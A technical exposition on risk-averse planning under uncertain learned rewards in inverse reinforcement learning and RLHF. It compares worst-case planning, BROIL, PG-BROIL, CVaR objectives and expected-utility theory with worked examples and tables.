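Measuring β is difficult because the choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward, so a careful demonstrator with weak preferences behaves exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration task in which the reward is known. However, a prior or a fixed norm for the weights can also set the reward's scale. Ghosal and colleagues used four known rewards and asked for five pieces of feedback on each. In simulations, the resulting estimates of β led to almost as little regret as the true value. But they measured the regret from planning for the mean reward, so their experiments don't show whether a fitted β would make a risk estimate reliable.

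Some mistakes follow a pattern that no value of β describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted demonstrator who heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away to notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. Across the biases simulated in the paper, using the wrong model of the demonstrator harmed inference much more than the biases themselves did. More demonstrations of the same kind would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, and the regret bound would fall.

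*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for language models, which is to set β separately for each human comparison according to its likely reliability. Doubtful comparisons then have less influence on the learned reward, but someone has to identify them first.

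## Planning that weighs the bad cases

A designer who finds that a policy does badly under some plausible rewards can plan again, keeping all the sampled rewards instead of reducing them to one. The simplest way is to choose the policy whose lowest return across the samples is highest.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned this way in their 2017 Lavaland experiments. Given sampled weights w₁, …, w_N, their robot looks for the trajectory ξ that maximises

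min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is the trajectory's total of each feature. A second version takes the minimum separately at each time step and adds up the results:

Σₜ ( min over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ) )

The step-by-step version is more cautious, because a different sample can be the worst one at each step. Suppose a route crosses gravel and then moss. One sample gives gravel −10 and moss 0, and the other gives gravel 0 and moss −10. The route returns −10 under either sample, but the step-by-step version scores it −20 because it takes the lower reward at each step.

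Despite this exaggeration, the step-by-step version was much more reliable in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the number of samples was limited. When the minimum is taken at each step, different samples can penalise different bad terrains, but taking it over the whole trajectory requires a single sample that penalises them all. If each of five terrains is bad in 10% of samples, independently of the others, then 50 samples are 99.5% likely to include one that penalises a given terrain, but the chance that one of them penalises all five is about 1 in 2,000.

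The step-by-step version is also easier to compute. It assigns each state the lowest reward that any sample gives it, which produces a single, deliberately pessimistic reward function that an ordinary planner can maximise. The whole-trajectory version can't be reduced to an ordinary MDP in this way, because the worst sample depends on the entire route.

Researchers still study worst-case planning for its own sake. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward-robust reinforcement learning as a search for the policy that does best under the worst reward in a given set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, if the set is closed and bounded, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. But there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, whereas there always is one for the mean reward.

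Suppose a robot in room 1 can pull a lever worth t or leave it alone for 0, where t lies somewhere between −1 and 1. In room 2 it always receives −t. A robot that always starts in room 1 should leave the lever alone, because pulling it could return −1. If the robot is equally likely to start in either room, pulling the lever gives an expected return of 0 whatever t is, while leaving it alone could give −0.5. The best action in room 1 therefore depends on how often the robot starts in room 2.

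### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Worst-case planning is sensitive to where each feature has its zero, a choice that usually doesn't matter. Shifting all the features by a constant vector φ₀ adds wᵢ·φ₀ to every option's return under sample i. As with CVaR, these constants can change which option the planner chooses. In this example, the shift subtracts 1 from both options' returns under sample A and 5 under sample B.

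| Option | Sample A | Sample B | Worst case | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, after the shift | 9 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2, after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case planner takes option 1 before the shift and option 2 after it, although option 1's mean reward is 4 points higher both times. The options themselves haven't changed, and just recording a temperature in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius can cause such a shift. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that setting every feature of one option to zero makes the planner choose that option unless another is better under every sample.

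Their solution is to subtract a reference value from the return under each sample before taking the minimum. They compared three:

- **The starting state.** Setting its reward to zero under every sample makes staying put a safe default, so the robot tends not to move when its estimates vary widely.
- **The training behaviour.** The reference is the return, under each sample, of the feature counts that the written reward produced on the training map. The robot then defaults to behaviour that resembles its training.
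- **All possible trajectories.** The reference is log Σ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)), summed over all trajectories ξ. This roughly corrects for how much reward is available under each sample, so the robot picks a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives.

The training behaviour worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route like the ones it already knew. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. In a flooded building, for instance, neither staying put nor behaving as usual may be safe.

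### Why the worst case is too cautious

Worst-case planning also ignores probabilities and possible gains, and a reference point doesn't correct this. A robot that avoids unknown lava will therefore avoid unknown gold too. Suppose an unfamiliar object is worth +100 under 99 samples and −1 under one, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The robot leaves it alone, and would do the same if the 99 samples put the object's value at +1,000,000.

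In the road-and-shortcut example, the shortcut returns −64 with 5% probability and at least −9 otherwise. A worst-case planner takes the road, which returns −10. But it would also take a road that returned −63, because it considers only the shortcut's worst return, −64. It would do so even if the probability of −64 were one in a million, as long as that case appeared among the samples.

The policy also depends on how many samples the designer draws. If a policy's return is normally distributed over the posterior, the worst of 10 samples is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 1,000 is 3.2 below, so drawing more samples makes the robot more cautious. The CVaR over the worst 5% of cases instead converges to 2.1 standard deviations below the mean as the number of samples grows.

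Brown and colleagues warn that a system that considers only improbable events can behave nonsensically, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They wanted a method that could be cautious while still taking the average into account.

### BROIL

Their method, which they published in 2020, is called Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL). It chooses the policy that maximises

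λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of the return

where both quantities describe the spread of the policy's expected return over the reward posterior. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and also sets q, the share of worst cases that the CVaR covers.

This policy is hard to find because early choices affect which states come later, so a policy's return is not a linear function of its action probabilities. BROIL instead searches over discounted visit counts, which Brown and colleagues call occupancies. If u(s, a) is the count for action a in state s, the expected return under a reward R is R·u, which is linear in u.

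Not every list of occupancies is possible, since a robot can be in a state only if it started there or moved there from another state. For every state s′,

Σ_a u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a)

Any non-negative u that satisfies these equations corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b).

The CVaR formula contains the term max(0, σ − Rᵢ·u) for each sampled reward Rᵢ, and this term is not linear. BROIL replaces it with a new variable zᵢ. If pᵢ is the probability of sample i, the problem becomes

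maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ(Rᵢ·u) + (1 − λ)( σ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ / q )

over u, σ and z, subject to the equations above and to zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ·u, zᵢ ≥ 0 and u ≥ 0. Raising zᵢ lowers the objective, so the solver makes it as small as the constraints allow, which is exactly max(0, σ − Rᵢ·u). The objective and all the constraints are now linear, so standard linear programming software can find the best policy.

At λ = 1, only the first term remains. It equals R̄·u, where R̄ is the mean reward, so BROIL returns the mean-reward policy. At λ = 0, with q small enough to cover only the worst sample, BROIL becomes whole-trajectory worst-case planning. Intermediate settings give policies between the two. Brown and colleagues used CVaR rather than VaR partly because optimising a policy for VaR is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain, so no efficient general method is known.

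The linear program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues compare this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size. However, that method handled aleatoric risk, so it had to account for how chance spreads the return of a single policy. BROIL needs only one expected return for each sampled reward. Its two minutes also exclude the time needed to sample the posterior.

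BROIL often produces policies that choose at random, as it did for some of the ageing machines in the factory example. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and one route returns −10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, while another route does the reverse. Always taking the same route has a worst expected return of −10, while tossing a coin has an expected return of −5 under both rewards. Randomising protects a factory with many machines, but a robot that makes the journey once still has a 50% chance of receiving −10. BROIL's CVaR doesn't include this risk, because it measures the spread between rewards and not the spread between runs.

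### What λ does to the choice of route

The shortcut has a mean return of −8.25 and a CVaR of −64 over the worst 5% of cases, while the road returns −10 in every case. BROIL takes the shortcut only if

−8.25λ − 64(1 − λ) > −10

which requires λ to exceed about 0.97. A designer who puts even 5% of the weight on the CVaR gets a vehicle that stays on the road. Randomising does not help here, because every increase in the probability of taking the shortcut changes the objective by the same amount. The vehicle therefore takes one route or the other every time.

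A small change in λ has a large effect because BROIL's objective gives the −64 outcome a weight of 0.05λ + (1 − λ). This weight is 5% at λ = 1, about 8% at λ = 0.97, 24% at λ = 0.8 and 53% at λ = 0.5. So BROIL evaluates a policy as a mean-reward planner would if it overstated the probability of the rewards that are worst for that policy. At λ = 0.5, the midpoint of the range, it treats a 1-in-20 danger as more likely than not.

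The same λ is less cautious if the CVaR covers more cases. Over the worst 25%, the shortcut's CVaR is −20, and BROIL takes the shortcut whenever λ exceeds 0.85. λ and the fraction of cases the CVaR covers therefore have to be interpreted together. Demonstrations don't determine either setting, so a designer has to decide how much average return to give up for protection against the bad cases. To compare the options, the designer can solve the linear program for several values of λ and look at the resulting means and CVaRs.

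### One demonstration on red and white cells

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a small grid of red and white cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration stayed on white cells and ended at the exit. It suggested that white was better than red, but not by how much, and it didn't show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells. The researchers drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior, scaled each one's weights to unit norm, and set the CVaR to cover the worst 5% of cases.

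They tried BROIL with two measures of performance. The first is the policy's return, and the second is that return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. They call the second measure baseline regret, although a higher value is better. They also ran maximum-entropy IRL and linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), a worst-case method from 2008.

| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
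| Mean reward (BROIL with λ = 1) | Takes a shortcut through red cells |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Moves very randomly, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |
| LPAL | Avoids red, but moves very randomly and doesn't always leave quickly |
| BROIL on return, λ = 0 | Takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| BROIL on baseline regret, λ = 0 | Avoids red completely |

The most cautious policy in terms of return still crossed red. To see why, suppose that two rewards are equally likely. Under the first, each white cell gives −0.1 and each red cell −1. Under the second, both colours give −0.7. A shortcut crosses three white cells and one red cell, while a detour crosses seven white cells, as the demonstrator did. Without discounting, the returns are as follows:

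| Route | Return, first reward | Return, second reward | Minus demonstrator, first reward | Minus demonstrator, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −1.3 | −2.8 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| Detour | −0.7 | −4.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner judges routes by return, the worst case for both is the second reward, which gives every step a large penalty. The planner therefore takes the shorter route and ignores the possibility that red is especially bad. If it first subtracts the demonstrator's return, the second reward is no longer the main concern, because the demonstrator would have incurred those penalties too. The remaining risk is that the shortcut loses 0.6 if red is bad, so the planner takes the detour. The mean favours the shortcut by 0.75 with either measure, because subtracting the demonstrator's return changes both routes' scores by the same amount under each reward.

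A designer who wants a robot to avoid whatever the demonstrator avoided should therefore use baseline regret. This relies on the demonstrator behaving sensibly, since a careless demonstrator would make careless behaviour look safe. The baseline-regret policy also tends to cross more red as λ rises, until it becomes the mean-reward policy at λ = 1.

LPAL's random behaviour follows from how Brown and colleagues adapted it. The original method requires the designer to know which features are good and which are bad, so a policy can try to collect more of the good ones than the demonstrator did. Brown and colleagues removed this requirement and allowed any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The worst case is then

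min over w of (μ − μ_E)·w = −(largest gap between μ and μ_E in any feature)

where μ_E holds the demonstrator's feature counts. Any departure from the demonstrator now counts as a loss under some reward, even one that contradicts the demonstration, so the best that LPAL can do is match the demonstrator's counts. That explains why it wandered over white cells instead of leaving quickly. The test is therefore a good illustration of ignoring likelihood, but it underrates LPAL for tasks where the designer does know the signs.

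Brown and colleagues report that both versions of BROIL outperformed maximum-entropy IRL and LPAL, and that the baseline-regret policies had a higher mean and a higher CVaR than either. But they evaluated the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had used for planning, and the grid had no true reward. The comparison with maximum-entropy IRL also gives little evidence about risk, because that method's policy was random by design. The comparison between λ = 1 and λ = 0 is more informative, because the posterior stays the same and only the attitude to risk changes. It shows that this attitude can determine whether a robot crosses red, but not which choice is right.

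### Learning the policy by trial and error

BROIL's linear program needs a list of every state and a model of where each action leads. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements in 2021 with a policy-gradient version, PG-BROIL, which repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward, and average the scores to estimate the policy's return under each.
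3. Find σ, the return that marks the edge of the worst cases. The objective is made of straight segments that meet at the estimated returns, so the program only has to try each of those returns.
4. Compute how much better or worse than average each action was under each reward, and combine these advantages with extra weight on the rewards in the tail.
5. Make the actions with a high combined advantage more likely.

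A reward with probability pᵢ has a weight of λpᵢ in the fourth step. If the policy's return under that reward is at or below σ, the weight rises to

pᵢ( λ + (1 − λ)/q )

Suppose there are 20 equally likely rewards, the CVaR covers the worst 10%, and λ is 0.15. The two rewards in the tail each get a weight of about 43%, and the other 18 get 0.75% each. As training improves the policy under those two rewards, others may take their place in the tail. Scoring trajectories under many rewards takes extra computation, but the robot doesn't have to collect more experience, and collecting experience is usually the slow part.

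The formula treats a reward at the edge of the tail as lying entirely inside it. In the pointmass task, the −500 terrain had a probability of 5% while the tail covered only 4%, so its tail weight is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 instead of 1. This makes training slightly more cautious than λ implies. The error grows when each sample's probability is large relative to q, which is a reason to use many samples.

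Training becomes unstable when λ is close to zero. At λ = 0, the 18 rewards outside the tail have no weight, so an update can damage the policy under any of them without penalty. One of them may then become the worst case, and the next update may push the policy in a different direction. In the pointmass task, a 20% weight on the mean improved even the worst cases, so a little weight there seems to help even a designer who cares only about bad cases. Javed and colleagues suspect that the abrupt switch in the weights at σ causes the instability. They tried replacing CVaR with the entropic risk measure, which changes the weights smoothly, but the results were similar.

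### CVaR with approximate posteriors

In their 2026 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues found little difference between CVaR and mean-reward planning when using ValueWalk's accurate posterior. They also compared the two kinds of planning using the faster approximations, QVIRL and AVRIL. This table shows every policy's average and worst-case scores under ValueWalk's posterior, again on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the optimal one.

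| Policy | Average return over the posterior | Average in the worst 10% of cases | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL, mean reward | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | 5.4 | −86.3 | −22.2 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 27.1 | 14.0 | 36.7 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 64.0 | −4.1 | 100 |

With QVIRL, caution lowered the average by almost 17 points and improved the worst cases by less than one point, which is well within the margin of error. A planner that focuses on the worst cases relies on the tail of the posterior, the part an approximation is most likely to get wrong. Caution improved all three measures with AVRIL, but AVRIL's mean-reward policy was worse than acting at random, which left a lot of room for improvement.

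The last row shows that a learner required to be safe under the posterior has to reject the truly optimal policy, and no method can avoid this. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the optimal policy does not avoid the uncertain ones. Under the posterior it therefore looks reckless, averaging −4.1 in the worst cases. Only more information about the reward could justify choosing it.

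### Rewards that are themselves random

QVIRL and BROIL address epistemic risk. Wu and colleagues also train a policy by maximising CVaR, but mainly to deal with aleatoric risk. In their distributional IRL, the reward for the same action in the same state can vary, and the method infers its distribution from demonstrations.

Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's average return is at least as high as the learner's. Wu and colleagues compare the whole distributions instead. For every threshold z, the demonstrator's return should be no more likely than the learner's to fall at or below z, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. If F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the two probabilities, the method adjusts the reward distribution to reduce

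∫ max(0, F_E(z) − F_π(z)) dz

and then updates the policy to maximise the CVaR of its return, over the worst 5% of cases in the main experiments.

In a test with 25 cells, two goals had high rewards, but the reward at one of them varied with a standard deviation of 1. A risk-averse demonstrator went to the reliable goal in nine of ten episodes. The method identified both goals and that the reward at one of them varied.

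Wu and colleagues also used simulated robots that occasionally incurred large penalties. HalfCheetah, a running robot, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. The other two robots risked penalties when they leaned too far. Each method learned from 10 demonstrations by a risk-averse policy, and the table gives average returns over five seeds. ValueDICE is an imitation method that considers only expected return.

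| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

Distributional IRL roughly matched the demonstrator on all three. The demonstrator was maximising CVaR, so the learner's assumption about its attitude to risk was right. Wu and colleagues found that other risk measures also worked if they were not too far from the demonstrator's.

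This method draws a new reward at every step, so it would underestimate the danger of a reward that is fixed but unknown. As with repeated trips along the shortcut, independent losses average out over time, but losses from a fixed reward do not. Wu and colleagues leave modelling the correlations between rewards to future work. They also criticise Bayesian IRL for missing the variability of the random goal, but the Bayesian posterior describes a different quantity, the uncertainty about the average reward.

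### Unknown constraints

Sometimes the designer knows the reward and needs demonstrations only to show what to avoid. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a method for this case called SafeQIL. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability d(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations. States that look unfamiliar receive a penalty of log d(s), which is −0.7 at a probability of 50% and −4.6 at 1%. SafeQIL also discourages value estimates for actions in an unfamiliar state that exceed a value taken from a similar demonstrated state. This should keep the robot from pursuing a high reward into places that the demonstrators may have had reasons to avoid.

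Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. Each cell below gives the reward followed by the cost of safety violations, averaged over three seeds. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a posterior over the constraints.

| Task | No constraints | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 27.5; 49.2 | 21.9; 63.0 | 5.3; 34.2 | 11.4; 0 |
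| Circling within boundaries | 58.8; 392.2 | 26.3; 5.5 | 27.1; 29.3 | 24.3; 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 19.5; 299.3 | −14.1; 34.7 | −3.8; 70.1 | 14.1; 0 |
| Pushing an object | 1.5; 245.4 | −9.1; 55.8 | −0.6; 57.2 | 7.5; 0 |

SafeQIL reduced violations by 30% to 92% compared with learning that ignored the constraints. But the human demonstrators had no violations and got higher rewards than SafeQIL on every task except circling. SafeQIL's reward was negative on the two hardest tasks, which means that much of its safety came with a failure to do the task.

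The risk here is epistemic because the robot doesn't know which states are forbidden, but SafeQIL has no posterior over constraints. Its caution therefore depends on how unfamiliar a state looks rather than how much harm is plausible there. Like a worst-case planner, it would avoid an unfamiliar state even if the state contained gold. Papadopoulos and Vouros also describe uncertainty-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which models both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

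### Risk-averse training of language models

The same distinction matters for language models, because "risk-averse" training may not protect against a faulty reward model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF, introduced by Chaudhary and colleagues in 2024, that maximises the average score of the lowest-scoring share of responses to each prompt. This strongly discourages occasional terrible answers, even when the model's answers are usually good. But a single reward model supplies all the scores, so this objective addresses aleatoric risk, the chance of sampling a bad response. If the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, that response isn't in the lowest-scoring share, and the objective doesn't train the model to avoid it.

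Protecting against a wrong reward model requires an estimate of how uncertain its scores are. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates this uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models or by prompting a language model, and uses the estimate when optimising the policy. This addresses epistemic risk, at least where the ensemble's members give different scores.

Representing the uncertainty does not by itself make training cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* considers a common probabilistic approach in which the chance that a response is "optimal" is proportional to exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty and not the rationality coefficient. Averaging this over an uncertain score r is equivalent to using the score

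β log E[exp(r/β)]

which is never lower than the mean of r. With β = 1, a response that scores either +1 or −1 with equal probability has an effective score of 0.43, whereas a response that certainly scores 0 has an effective score of 0. Training would therefore favour the uncertain response, although a planner that used the mean would be indifferent. Reversing both signs gives the entropic risk measure that Javed and colleagues tried, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], and the uncertain response then scores −0.43.

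## When the mean reward is the right target

Risk-averse planning gives up some average return to do better in the bad cases. According to expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, this is a mistake if the rewards already measure how much each outcome matters.

### The expected-utility argument

An action's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. In IRL, each candidate reward function is one way the world might be, and a policy's return under that function is its utility in that case. If all the candidates share a scale, a policy's expected utility is its mean return over the posterior. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward maximises this expected utility.

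The mean reward already reflects the uncertainty the learner inferred, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that acting on the mean ignores it. In the example of the delivery vehicle's shortcut, the terrain has a mean reward of −4.25, and −3 of that comes from the 5% chance of −60.

Whether −3 is enough depends on what a utility measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* describes how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences between gambles in 1944. Suppose the vehicle's owner assigns −10 to the road and −4 to a trouble-free shortcut. To find the utility of serious damage, she can ask what risk of it would make the two routes equally attractive. If her answer is 10%, damage has a utility of −64, because 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−64) = −10. If she feared damage more and answered 5%, its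 utility would be −124, so the utility already reflects her attitude to risk.

The shortcut has a 5% chance of damage, which has a utility of −64, so an owner who would accept a 10% chance should want the vehicle to take it. BROIL rejects the shortcut if λ is 0.8 and the CVaR covers the worst 5% of cases. Its score for the shortcut is −19.4, the same as a mean-reward planner would give if damage had a utility of −287. The utility of −64 already reflects the owner's dislike of damage, so BROIL's extra caution counts that dislike twice.

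Demonstrations can lead to the same double counting. Suppose a demonstrator takes a detour that lowers her reward by 2 to avoid a 10% chance of slipping into a ditch. A learner that assumes she cares only about average reward will infer that a fall would lower her reward by about 20 or more. If a fall would lower it by only 12 and she took the detour because she dislikes gambles, the inferred reward already includes her caution, and maximising CVaR would add more caution on top of it.

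Expected-utility theory also requires a kind of consistency called the sure-thing principle. If two policies have the same return under some reward function, that reward function shouldn't affect the choice between them. CVaR can violate this. Suppose three rewards are equally likely, and both routes return the same amount c under the third:

| Route | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
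| Direct | 2 | 12 | c |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | c |

The direct route has the higher mean return whatever c is. The CVaR over the worst two-thirds of cases is the average of a route's two lowest returns. If c is 10, the CVaR is 6 for the direct route and 4 for the detour. If c is 0, it is 1 for the direct route and 2 for the detour. A planner that maximises CVaR therefore switches to the detour when c drops from 10 to 0, even though c is the same for both routes.

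### Whether learned rewards are utilities

The vehicle's owner measured damage, but IRL doesn't measure rewards the same way, and the difference can change a decision. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If carrying it has a utility of 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it.

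When a demonstrator chooses between guaranteed outcomes, her choices mainly show how she ranks them. The Boltzmann model infers how much she prefers one outcome to another from how often she makes mistakes, but the inferred differences may not match the risks she would accept. The mean reward also depends on how the designer scales each candidate reward.

This weakens the case for the mean, but it doesn't favour CVaR, because CVaR averages the same numbers over fewer cases. A more direct solution is to include the doubt about scale in the posterior. If the damage recorded as −64 is equally likely to be −64 or −200, the shortcut's mean return falls from −8.25 to −11.65, and a mean-reward planner takes the road.

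Some philosophers also deny that utilities can capture every reasonable attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022) compares two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at a very valuable gain. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected-utility theory can explain both preferences only by giving the second cup less utility than the first, which misdescribes the second drinker. For someone like her, a CVaR term represents an attitude to risk that her utilities leave out, so adding it doesn't count her risk aversion twice.

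The same entry reports a theorem by Rabin (2000) on a problem with putting all of a person's caution into her utilities. If someone maximises expected utility and, however rich she is, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. An agent using BROIL can avoid this result. If each dollar counts as one unit of return, λ is 0.9 and the CVaR covers the worst 5%, the agent refuses the first gamble but accepts the second once the possible gain exceeds about $1,222. A CVaR term can therefore represent moderate caution sensibly, provided that the losses don't already include that caution.

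### Who bears the loss

Another argument for using the mean is that it works well in the long run, because the average result of many independent gambles is almost certainly close to the expected value. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility lists objections, including that people make many important decisions only once and that repeated gambles may not be independent. In IRL, repeated trips over the same terrain are not independent because they share one unknown reward.

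A manufacturer's vehicles can face risks that are closer to independent. Suppose 1,000 vehicles serve different owners on unrelated terrain, and each makes one trip. The shortcuts cost about 8,250 in total, with a standard deviation of about 410, compared with 10,000 for the roads. But if all the vehicles cross the same kind of terrain, the shortcuts have a 5% chance of costing 64,000.

Even with unrelated terrain, about 50 owners suffer serious damage while the others save 6 or 1 each. The 50 could reasonably object that they never agreed to the gamble. Their losses are also hard to weigh against the other owners' savings because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, utilities based on each person's own preferences give no clear way to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

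Using CVaR doesn't involve getting the owners' consent either. If the chance of damage were 0.1%, BROIL with λ = 0.8 would take the shortcut, and about one owner in 1,000 would still suffer the damage. Asking the owners, or limiting the harm that a vehicle may risk on their behalf, answers this objection better.

### When the probabilities are in doubt

Expected-utility theory also needs a single probability for each candidate reward. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this with an example published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they give black a probability below 1/3. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they give black a probability above 1/3.

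In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the single probability distribution with a set of them. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, then picks the option with the highest such minimum. They derive this rule from axioms that include an aversion to uncertainty and a weaker version of the usual independence condition.

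The rule suits a robot on terrain that the demonstrations never showed, because the posterior there may be only the designer's guess. If she considers any probability of damage from 1% to 10% reasonable, the shortcut's mean return ranges from −5.85 to −11.25, while the road always returns −10. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good under every distribution in the set, and neither route meets that test. The road is "subjectively rational" because its lowest expected utility is higher than the shortcut's.

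CVaR is a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Maximising CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution in which no candidate reward is more than 20 times as probable as under the posterior. For the shortcut, this means planning as if the probability of damage were 100% rather than 5%. With λ = 0.8, BROIL allows a factor of 4.8, which gives damage the 24% weight described earlier. A designer can therefore choose λ by judging how wrong the posterior might be. If she thinks damage is at most twice as likely as under the posterior, the matching λ is about 0.95.

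Planning for the worst distribution may still be too pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that takes a weighted average of an option's expected utility under the best estimate and its lowest expected utility. The weight on the first is the decision-maker's confidence in the estimate. If the designer's best estimate is 5% and her range is 1% to 10%, she should take the shortcut when her confidence exceeds 42%.

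*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) makes the more serious criticism that accepting choices like Ellsberg's as rational leads to absurd behaviour, such as avoiding information. This can happen with CVaR in the example of the direct route and the detour. Suppose c is 0, and the robot can ask whether reward C is the true one without losing any reward. If it is, the routes are equally good. If it isn't, A and B remain equally likely, and the CVaR over the worst two-thirds is now 4.5 for the direct route and 4 for the detour, so the robot goes direct. Before asking, however, the robot rates the direct route at 1 and the detour at 2, so if it foresees that asking could make it go direct, it would rather not ask.

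That would be a bad trait in a system whose main safeguard is asking its users what they want. In *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), Siniscalchi replies that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are in doubt. A designer could, for example, commit the robot to the detour before it asks. The question would then do no harm, but the robot would take the detour even after learning that the direct route was better by its own criterion. A mean-reward planner doesn't face this problem, because a free answer never lowers the expected return it can achieve.

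### What 100 gridworlds show about caution

The posterior is often least accurate in its tail, and errors there affect the mean and CVaR differently. If the chance of damage is 10% instead of 5%, the shortcut's mean return falls by 3, while its CVaR over the worst 5% stays at −64. If the chance is still 5% but the return after damage is −128 instead of −64, the mean falls by only 3.2, while the CVaR falls by 64. CVaR therefore suits a designer who knows roughly how bad the worst case is but not how likely it is, and is much less dependable if she doesn't know how bad it could be.

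A planner can be cautious even if its designer doesn't list the dangers in advance. *Learning to be Cautious* (2025) uses an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about the reward, then computes policies robust to that uncertainty. Without safety tuning for any task, the policies were cautious in every task tested, including those where the cautious action was hard to identify.

The 2026 gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues show how much the benefit of caution depends on the posterior. The table compares the scores for all three posteriors, with standard errors. As before, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100, and the worst cases come from ValueWalk's posterior.

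| Posterior | Planning | Return under the true reward | Average in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (nearly exact) | Mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk (nearly exact) | CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL (approximate) | Mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL (approximate) | CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL (poor) | Mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
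| AVRIL (poor) | CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |

With ValueWalk, the criterion made no detectable difference to the average score. CVaR led by 0.4, which is well within the errors. The test favoured the mean, because the learner had the right β and nearly the right prior. When both are right and the posterior is exact, no policy can have a higher expected return under the true reward than the mean-reward policy. The prior was slightly off because it didn't account for the fact that the cells with the highest rewards also ended the task. The scoring may also have contributed to CVaR's lead, because it gives more weight to gridworlds where the optimal policy is only slightly better than a random one.

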